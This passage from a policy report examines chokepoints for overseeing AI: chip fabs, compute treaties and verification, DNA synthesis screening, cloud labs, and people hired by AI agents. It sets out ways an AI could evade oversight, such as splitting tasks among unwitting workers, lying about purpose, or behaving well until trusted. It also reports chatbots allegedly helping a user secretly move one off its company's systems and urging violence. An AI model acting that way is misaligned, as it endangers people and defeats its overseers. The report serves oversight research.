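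Governments have already used one of these chokepoints. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the sale. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI chips with older lithography machines. The chips run, but they cost more to make and use more power for the same work. An AI trying to become self-sufficient could presumably use worse chips too, so losing ASML's best machines would slow it down without stopping it. It would still need pure wafers, working factories and people who knew how to run them.

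### Four and a half years in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, started building in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and said it would bring in technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date but about four and a half years after the announcement. TSMC's first plant in Japan, which makes older types of chip, took about three years. Denain and Rivière estimated that a new robot factory in China would take six to twelve months.

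An overseer watching for new chip plants would therefore have years to act, long enough even to negotiate a treaty. Chip plants are also hard to miss, since each costs billions of dollars and depends on equipment from a few suppliers.

Because of the long wait, supply also falls behind when demand jumps. Cotra said in her conversation with Lee that AI companies were already straining TSMC, and that it wasn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expected within a year or two. In 2026 memory ran short as well. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and advance orders for AI now take about half of the available memory capacity, and expects phone prices to rise sharply as a result. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage because it uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, by Micron's estimate. The lag comes partly from building time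 and partly from caution, since memory makers lost a lot of money in their last glut.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even with the factories intact, an AI without human workers might not be able to run them. Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this matters. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down.

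Cotra replies that chipmakers will have trained AI systems on this work before any such crisis, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error would be slow in a chip plant. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an AI that changed a setting early in the process might wait most of that time to learn whether the chips worked. Engineers have quicker tests for single steps, but faults caused by several steps together are harder to catch early.

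TSMC's Arizona plant offers some evidence on the first reply. The company sent American recruits to Taiwan for training and Taiwanese staff to Arizona, and in early 2025 it said that the new plant's share of working chips was comparable to that in Taiwan. Tacit knowledge can evidently move to a new workforce within a few years if the people who have it are there to teach. In Lee's thought experiment those people are gone, but an AI that took control and kept the engineers at work would be in a position closer to that of the Arizona plant.

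It is unclear how quickly chipmakers will automate the remaining jobs. In modern plants, vehicles on ceiling rails already carry wafers between machines, and software routes them. Lee suspected that most routine work is already automated and that people stay because machines break, sometimes at night. If so, replacing them would save wages without making a plant much faster. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that the shortage of trained workers comes up whenever people discuss moving chipmaking to the United States. Cotra expected the main gain to come from building more plants, because TSMC is not adding capacity fast enough. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought the hard part might be expertise rather than physical work that robots could do.

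Collier also raised the harder problem that thousands of suppliers make the parts and chemicals a chip plant uses, and few of them have TSMC's incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, which brings back the disagreement about whether such robots will be any good within ten years.

Tacit knowledge is useful protection, but it is hard for an overseer to monitor. AI acquires it gradually, whenever a chipmaker trains a model on its repair records, and nobody outside the company would notice.

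### A limit of sixteen chips

The first proposal to use chips as a checkpoint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research needed, perhaps decades, but would let people keep using existing AI.

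The treaty would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025.

To enforce these limits, governments would find the existing chips, follow new ones out of the factories and put inspectors in the data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reason for so low a number becomes clear from how long they would take to train a model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that:

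- 16 chips × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second
- 10²² operations would take about 18 days
- 10²⁴ operations would take about five years

Less precise arithmetic could cut these times by half or more, but a secret group with 16 chips would still need years to exceed the upper limit.

The draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial feature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and anyone could train it without permission. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

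### Plan A: declare the chips and keep building

The second proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who guessed that AI-directed factories could make a billion robots a year. *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Its authors put the chance of anything like this happening at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

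Plan A would let companies keep building data centres and training better models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In return, each side could see what the other's chips were doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, lists the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. He compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and points out that chips are easier to regulate because fewer factories make them.

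Some tracking of AI chips already exists. Alexander notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers, and their customers' customers, as part of a decision to allow the sale of certain chips to China.

Investigators could probably account for nearly all AI chips. 80,000 Hours puts the share in large data centres that countries could declare at about 99%, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, reports an estimate that investigators could locate 98.5%. Big data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as cities, and sales records should lead to most of the chips held elsewhere.

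### Chips missing from the records

Sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. At that share, even if investigators located every legal chip, they could miss no more than about 4.5% of the smuggled ones and still find 98.5% of China's total.

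Smuggled chips may still be traceable with China's help. Smugglers hide them from American officials, but many of the chips probably sit in ordinary data centres in China that the Chinese government could point out. However, Plan A aims for an agreement that works even if China cheats, and a government that wanted to cheat could start with the chips that foreign records don't show to be in the country.

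Even the 1.5% expected to be missed is a lot of computing power. Epoch's median implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% is 30,000. By the same arithmetic as before, those could do 10²⁴ operations in less than a day, and they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, no more than a large factory. Missing that many chips would be a disastrous failure of enforcement under the draft treaty, but Plan A treats it as tolerable.

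Plan A argues that a hidden project would fall behind. The declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 65 to 1, and Alexander reports a calculation that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is plausible if progress depends mainly on computing power. But Plan A also requires companies to publish their training methods, which a secret laboratory could copy. Readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that someone might find an algorithm efficient enough to need few chips. The group replied that Plan A does slow work on algorithms, and that forbidding researchers to talk to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

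Phones and laptops are a smaller worry. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and laptops, and Astral Codex Ten points out that no government could secretly link up that many.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Finding a chip doesn't show how it is being used, because the same chip can train a new model or answer customers' questions. One way to tell is to limit how much data it can exchange. Chips that train a model together constantly send each other huge updates, while a chip answering questions mostly sends out text. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte if each parameter fills one byte. Inspectors could physically restrict the cables to 10 megabytes a second, so that a single full update would take more than a day to send. But researchers are working on training methods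 that need far less communication, and nobody knows how well these would work at the largest scale.

In July 2026 Alexander estimated that the technology for monitoring data centres was one to two years away. He acknowledged that the cryptographic controls meant to let either government halt a chip might not be ready in time, in which case cruder kill switches would have to be used instead. Scher and colleagues are warier of remote methods, because an owner could refuse to install the software and inspectors can't check for it on a chip they can't locate. They would start with people on site and develop tamper-resistant chips later.

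Cost should not be the obstacle to verification. According to 80,000 Hours, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Dean and Larsen (2026), who had earlier co-written Plan A, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company report its own chip use by logging every job its chips run. In their example, the share of computing that goes to making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. With extra audits, they think they could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's computing, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. That might be accurate enough to slow a race, but not nearly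 accurate enough to enforce a limit of sixteen chips.

### Whether the deal would last

Such an agreement would have to last a decade or more, and Alexander lists some discouraging precedents. The nuclear treaties START and New START held for a few decades before breaking down over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

If Plan A collapsed late, the race that followed could be faster than the one the plan had prevented, because both countries would have many more chips. The authors therefore want each country to be able to destroy the other's newer chips, an arrangement they call mutually assured compute destruction. They suggest giving the rival kill switches for those chips, or building new data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

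The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither the United States nor China would sign Plan A. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side uses the switch, and China, which already leads in robots, batteries and electricity, may not believe it needs rescuing. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. The essay's author then compared the plan to nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but no instrument can show that an AI project has become dangerous, so each side would worry that the other might use the switch for an unrelated reason. This second argument seems stronger, because an unmistakable warning matters a great deal when the response is to wreck a large part of a rival's economy.

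*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States would need threats as well as offers. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose starting with less demanding steps that build trust, and expect that leaders would go further if they understood that there was a 10% risk of extinction.

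One variant of Plan A would rely more on chip factories. A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the project, suggested in the comments on the launch post that governments severely restrict the supply of new chips instead of trying to hold back progress in algorithms. He guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors would only have to watch a few dozen large factories, and a country that broke the deal would need years to build more.

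### The chips already running

Stopping the factories would not affect the chips they have already shipped. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. With lifespans of five to seven years, most of those chips would still be working in 2029. If algorithms kept improving at the rate given in the draft treaty, after two years the same chips could also do work that would previously have required nine times as many.

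Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, even if they are a small share of the total. They are responding to some critics of the draft treaty, who think tracking down old chips is wasted effort because new ones will soon far outnumber them. Asking owners to volunteer their chips would not solve the problem, since each government would assume the other was holding some back.

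Scher and colleagues take more seriously the opposite complaint, that the treaty leaves too many chips in existence. A country that openly abandoned it could start training on its monitored chips at once. If governments had scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are relying on governments to react quickly. Plan A's switches have a similar limit, because they would destroy only what companies had built since the deal. Both countries would return to their position in 2029, when they were close to a race and frightened enough of it to sign.

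Both proposals work best if governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments would have to control everyday use through much more invasive inspections. Such a model could run on chips that its owner had properly declared, but if people knew where those chips were, they would at least know which buildings to disconnect.

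## Laboratories: screening DNA orders and remotely run experiments

A robot factory or chip plant takes months or years to build, but biology laboratories already exist in most large cities, and what they make can fit in a test tube. An AI that used them to make tiny self-copying machines might never need millions of robots. If it made a biological weapon, it could threaten huge numbers of people while still depending on humans.

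Ordering DNA already involves a physical checkpoint, since many companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping. The United States will soon enforce such checks for research it funds, but most of the world has no binding rule. The checks have also done badly in tests. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers have even fewer rules.

### From a data centre to a test tube

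In a conversation with Lee, Cotra said that tiny self-copying machines could make AI self-sufficient sooner than robots would, because this route wouldn't require a robot industry. She finds it hard to argue that this route is very unlikely.

Such machines are physically possible, since a bacterium builds copies of itself from simple nutrients. Lee compared aeroplanes with birds. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a bird, which is energy-efficient and can land on a branch. So an AI might gain a lot from machines that work like living things, but engineers are far from making one.

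Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a much faster version in 2022. In his scenario, a superintelligent AI works out the design by computation alone, orders the DNA online and persuades an unsuspecting person to do the lab work. The plan works only if the design is right almost the first time.

Sceptics doubt that anyone could get so far without long cycles of physical experiment. Lee allowed that it could take decades because the technology might need a new paradigm. Some recent evidence favours the optimists. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, note that AI now predicts the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments measure them, which saves a lot of testing. Evo, a family of AI models, has designed whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect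 bacteria. But only 16 of the roughly 300 designs tested worked, and researchers needed a laboratory to find out which.

The time this route takes depends mostly on the number of rounds of testing. If a self-copying machine needed 100 rounds at two weeks each, the work would take nearly four years, and extra tests within each round would help only if they reduced the number of rounds. With 20 rounds, it would take nine months. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about which number of rounds is closer to the truth. A more intelligent system would choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but nobody knows how many fewer.

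The closest thing to such a machine in today's science is probably mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous and urged researchers not to make them. They thought that making them was at least a decade away and would take large investments. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on its biosecurity plans, also treats mirror biology as a longer-term danger. A decade would give an overseer plenty of time, but the scientists assumed that humans would be doing the research.

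A biological weapon would take less invention, because dangerous pathogens already exist. Such a weapon would not make an AI self-sufficient, but an AI might use one as a threat, and a person might make one with an AI's help. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* suggests that a robotic system able to run biological laboratories by itself may already be enough to cause a catastrophe.

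### What a DNA provider checks

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, so a computer can store its sequence as a string of letters. A researcher who needs a particular piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories own benchtop synthesisers, machines that build DNA on site.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint for stopping misuse because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material. Synthesis is a weaker chokepoint than advanced chipmaking because more than 700 companies sell synthetic DNA, and no single supplier or government can block the whole trade.

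Providers that screen orders compare each one with a database of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers also need parts of pathogens, so the provider has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use. The US health department, in guidance summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks sellers to verify every recipient of such sequences and asks everyone involved in a transfer to record it.

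For small providers, Zakaria and colleagues recommend first checking the customer's institution, email and delivery address. For riskier orders, a provider might also ask to see licences or contact the institution's biosafety officer. If doubts remain, it can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

DNA orders arrive in days or weeks, which is far too little time for a government to debate each one. Screening works within that time because the rule is already in place when an order comes in, and the provider can refuse the order without asking anyone. A provider with working software therefore avoids the delay that war production officials faced when they rationed steel, who spent months agreeing on a system while the factories ran.

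The customer check was designed for human buyers. It can establish that a laboratory exists and has a reason to want the material, but not normally whether a person or a model chose the sequence. The database is meant to catch known dangers, which would not include a self-copying machine that nobody had ever built. Screening therefore protects better against biological weapons than against the nanotechnology Cotra has in mind.

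### Voluntary screening and its results

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA order screening back to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer, and a US advisory board recommended paying attention to the point where customers order DNA. By then, companies had begun developing screening software. The larger ones formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared procedure for checking orders and customers. An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, has also existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it.

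Most large DNA providers were screening orders by 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, but small ones were inconsistent. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of the 700 or more known providers. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because large companies handle more orders and some providers may screen without advertising it. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the companies they used, mostly because their countries had no clear rules.

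Providers that skip screening save money and deliver faster, so companies that screen have a commercial reason to want a law that binds everyone. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed one. In June 2026, a wide group of scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

A company may screen its orders badly. In one published test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 providers shipped material they should have stopped. The 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Major providers have since updated their methods to handle AI-designed proteins, but later tests found that the screening software still varied in quality.

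*Innovation Enables Responsibility*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that Google DeepMind has built a trial version of a watermark for AI-designed proteins that leaves their function intact. A DNA provider could use the watermark to recognise where such a design came from. It would help only with designs from tools that apply it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the targets of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. In the test of 38 providers, about 5% passed. The two measures are not quite the same, but the gap is very large to close in three years.

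Sentinel Bio also wants policies that keep bad actors from knowing which providers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it limits what the public can learn about how well screening works, so an outside overseer of AI would need access to confidential test results, presumably through a government agency.

### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House published a national DNA screening policy that replaced its 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. By October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.

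These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The old framework relied largely on suppliers to declare that they complied. Under the new one, NIST will test them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

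New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. This may be the most interesting part of the policy for AI oversight, because the check is built into the machine and applies whether the instruction comes from a scientist or from software.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages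 but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use.

The largest gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded labs may decide to screen all customers, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes, but nothing requires them to.

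| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, through their suppliers | Loss of funding, for up to five years | NTI |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None | Zakaria and colleagues |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly global revenue | Mehta and Hopkins |
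| China | No national screening policy | Nobody; some large companies screen voluntarily | None | Mehta and Hopkins |

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would close the American gap by having the Commerce Department write binding rules. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, every provider selling to American customers would have to screen orders, and auditors would test whether the checks worked.

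Such a law would reach well beyond the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to screen orders to keep those customers, so Mehta and Hopkins think the law could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate is reasonable if companies use one system for all their customers, but the benefit would be much smaller if they screened only American orders.

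The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers buyers as well as providers, and presents screening as one safeguard among several and an addition to existing law. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering whether to make screening a legal duty and whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large genome datasets. Unlike the American policy, the proposed European law would apply regardless of who paid for the research.

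China matters less as a DNA supplier than as a maker of robots or magnets. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, valued the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about 13% of the world total. Two large Chinese providers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the international consortium and say they follow its screening rules. Chinese researchers want the government to do more. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, argue that fixed lists of controlled organisms can't keep up with synthetic biology and AI, and that screening should supplement the lists and partly replace them.

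### Experiments designed by a model

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who never visit. They send instructions through software, and robots carry out most of the steps while staff keep the equipment stocked and working. An AI doesn't need to control its own robot to run experiments there, because it can send instructions in the same form as a human customer.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported such an experiment in February 2026. They connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Six rounds, covering more than 36,000 mixtures, cut the cost of the protein by about 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram.

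People chose the goal and the type of experiment, handled the reagents, and improved the procedures as the work went on. Software checked each design before it ran and rejected any that the equipment could not carry out. The result covered one protein in one system, so it shows that a model can improve a known process, which is much less than inventing a new kind of machine. Automation let the laboratory test about 6,000 mixtures in a round, but GPT-5 still had to wait for each round to finish before it could use the results.

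In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse asked an AI system called Robin a more open question: how to treat a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed drugs to test, analysed the data and suggested further experiments. It identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate treatment. People did all the laboratory work, and the project, including building Robin, took about two and a half months. But cell tests are only the start of finding a treatment, and clinical trials take years however good the model is.

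### Checks at the laboratory door

The DNA rules in the table cover genetic material and the machines that make it, but not which customers a cloud laboratory should accept or which experiments it should refuse. Cloud laboratories have no widely adopted equivalent of the DNA consortium's procedure, so each operator largely decides for itself. Many sell mainly to companies and universities under contract, so they know something about their customers. Ordinary biosafety laws still apply to the dangerous organisms a laboratory keeps.

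An operator is better placed to judge an experiment than a DNA provider. The provider sees one order, while the operator can see the instructions, the materials and often the results. The operator can also stop the robots halfway through. The main obstacle is that customers want to keep their research secret, so an operator may have promised not to look closely.

Much of the human review now happens because automation is incomplete. Someone who loads reagents or adapts a procedure can ask what the experiment is for. As robots take over those jobs, that opportunity disappears unless the operator keeps a person in the process. The British government warns that automated cloud laboratories also shift the risk from physical security towards digital and hardware security, and that these technologies are developing faster than policy can adapt. An operator that relied on software for its safety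 checks would have to protect that software from its customers' AI systems as well as from human intruders.

The most direct proposal is to copy what DNA providers do. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, published a recommendation that the US government write screening guidance for automated laboratories, as it had for DNA. Zakaria and colleagues mention a broader idea, "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules and emphasizes verifying users more than inspecting their requests. For AI-designed experiments, a laboratory operator could also keep logs for as long as American DNA suppliers must keep theirs, and require a named person to approve each new type of run.

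Requiring human approval only for new types of experiment, rather than for each of GPT-5's 36,000 mixtures, would slow routine work very little. It would be weaker protection against a patient AI, which could request only ordinary experiments until its reviewers trusted it. It would also do nothing about a company that built an automated laboratory for its own use, because no outside operator would have to approve the company's experiments. A government would need inspection powers to learn what the laboratory was making.

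## People hired or persuaded to act for AI systems

A technician who loads reagents for an AI system can ask what the experiment is for, but may not bother, or may believe a false answer. An AI can therefore depend on people who don't oversee it, which is probably the strongest objection to treating the period of dependence as a window for oversight.

An AI that wanted physical work done could pay people to do it, persuade them, threaten them or lie to them about its purpose. It could also divide the job so that nobody has much to report, for example by having one person rent a shed, another collect a parcel and a third connect some pipes. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that physical routes to harm mostly depend on people today, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. This need for cooperation is a safeguard only if at least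 one of those people understands the whole plan.

### Working to an AI's instructions

AI-directed human labour is physical work that people do on the instructions of an AI system. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. Workers would wear sensors, such as phone cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch them and give each one advice in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate large projects by adjusting the plan as people worked. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra imagined a stricter version, in which unskilled workers wear head cameras and earpieces and an AI directs them.

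None of this requires better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before robot factories. They estimate it could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour; the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
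| More manual workers | About 2× | Office workers move to manual jobs once AI does theirs |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

The first factor has the best support, because it comes partly from comparing people within the same firm, but some of the gap between workers must come from strength or experience, which an earpiece can't supply. The second has weaker support, because a top firm may have newer machines or a better product as well as better managers. It may also employ better workers, whom the first factor already counts. The third, a doubling of the manual workforce, is a guess, and the new recruits would need tools and machines. More modest guesses of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 for the three factors would give a 4.5-fold increase.

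Materials and equipment would also limit output. American aircraft production rose sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944, but it drew workers and metal from the rest of the economy. If all physical output had to rise tenfold, there would be no other sectors to draw from. Some processes would hardly speed up at all. A chip wafer, for example, takes about three months to make, no matter how good the advice technicians get. Tenfold is therefore better treated as a possible upper range than as a forecast, but even a doubling would matter because it could shorten the time needed to build robot factories.

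The change in who does the planning may matter more for oversight than the extra output. Managers and engineers usually know what a factory is for, so if AI takes over their work first, the people left on the site will be those who see the least of the overall plan. The cameras would leave a detailed record of every instruction, but an inspector could use it only with the legal power to demand it from the company.

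### What AI agents have hired people to do

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began offering people for hire to AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, then post a task and pay for it. By the company's count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026).

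Many of the jobs are odd. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* lists counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. One agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The company says on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it also collects data for AI and robotics firms and is experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat.

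Far fewer people have found work than have signed up. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 public listings on one day in February. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, and about 295 of them (2.4%) were filled. Another count in the paper gives 0.8%. The site's homepage listed 12,049 "bounties", or tasks, so Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads may also count places rather than ads. A reporter for WIRED offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI start-up, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

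It is also hard to tell how many of the employers are AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels meant for software. Some accounts posted at intervals of a minute or less, which suggests automation, but a person could have written the program and chosen the tasks. Only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular place.

By the end of May, more of the work was physical. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had coders read 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman; two rival sites were nearly empty. Of the 779 listings that were real tasks, 378 required some action in the physical world, which is a broader criterion than having to be at a set location. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and nobody had verified the labels.

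A few listings resemble the divided job that worries people. An account named "Clawdia" advertised for someone to deliver a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another system posted seven listings for workers to phone a public library and submit the answers to a web address, where software could read them. Both tasks may have been innocent, but a worker would have had no way to check.

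*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that can hire people gains their physical abilities, and so could commit physical crimes through them. The market for such hiring is currently too small and unreliable for an agent to build anything large. It already has plenty of willing workers, but is short of employers with serious work and the money to pay for it.

### Acting on a chatbot's supposed wishes

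Some people have acted for a chatbot without pay. In 2025 a man in New York State, who used the pseudonym James with reporters, came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious and that he had to free it from OpenAI. He spent $900 on a computer to house it and kept the project secret from the company, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). ChatGPT helped him work out what to buy and where, according to a CNN article carried by KION. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. He stopped after reading a newspaper article about a man with a similar delusion.

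Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, believed that Google's chatbot Gemini was his wife. His father's lawsuit alleges that in September 2025 Gemini sent him to a storage area near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. He went with knives, and Gemini had allegedly told him to leave no witnesses (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). No truck came, and he killed himself a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

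Neither case is good evidence that a chatbot had a plan of its own. There is no sign that the truck existed, and both cases could have grown out of long conversations in which the chatbot kept affirming what the user believed. But both men took costly or dangerous physical steps, and James hid what he was doing from the company that could have intervened.

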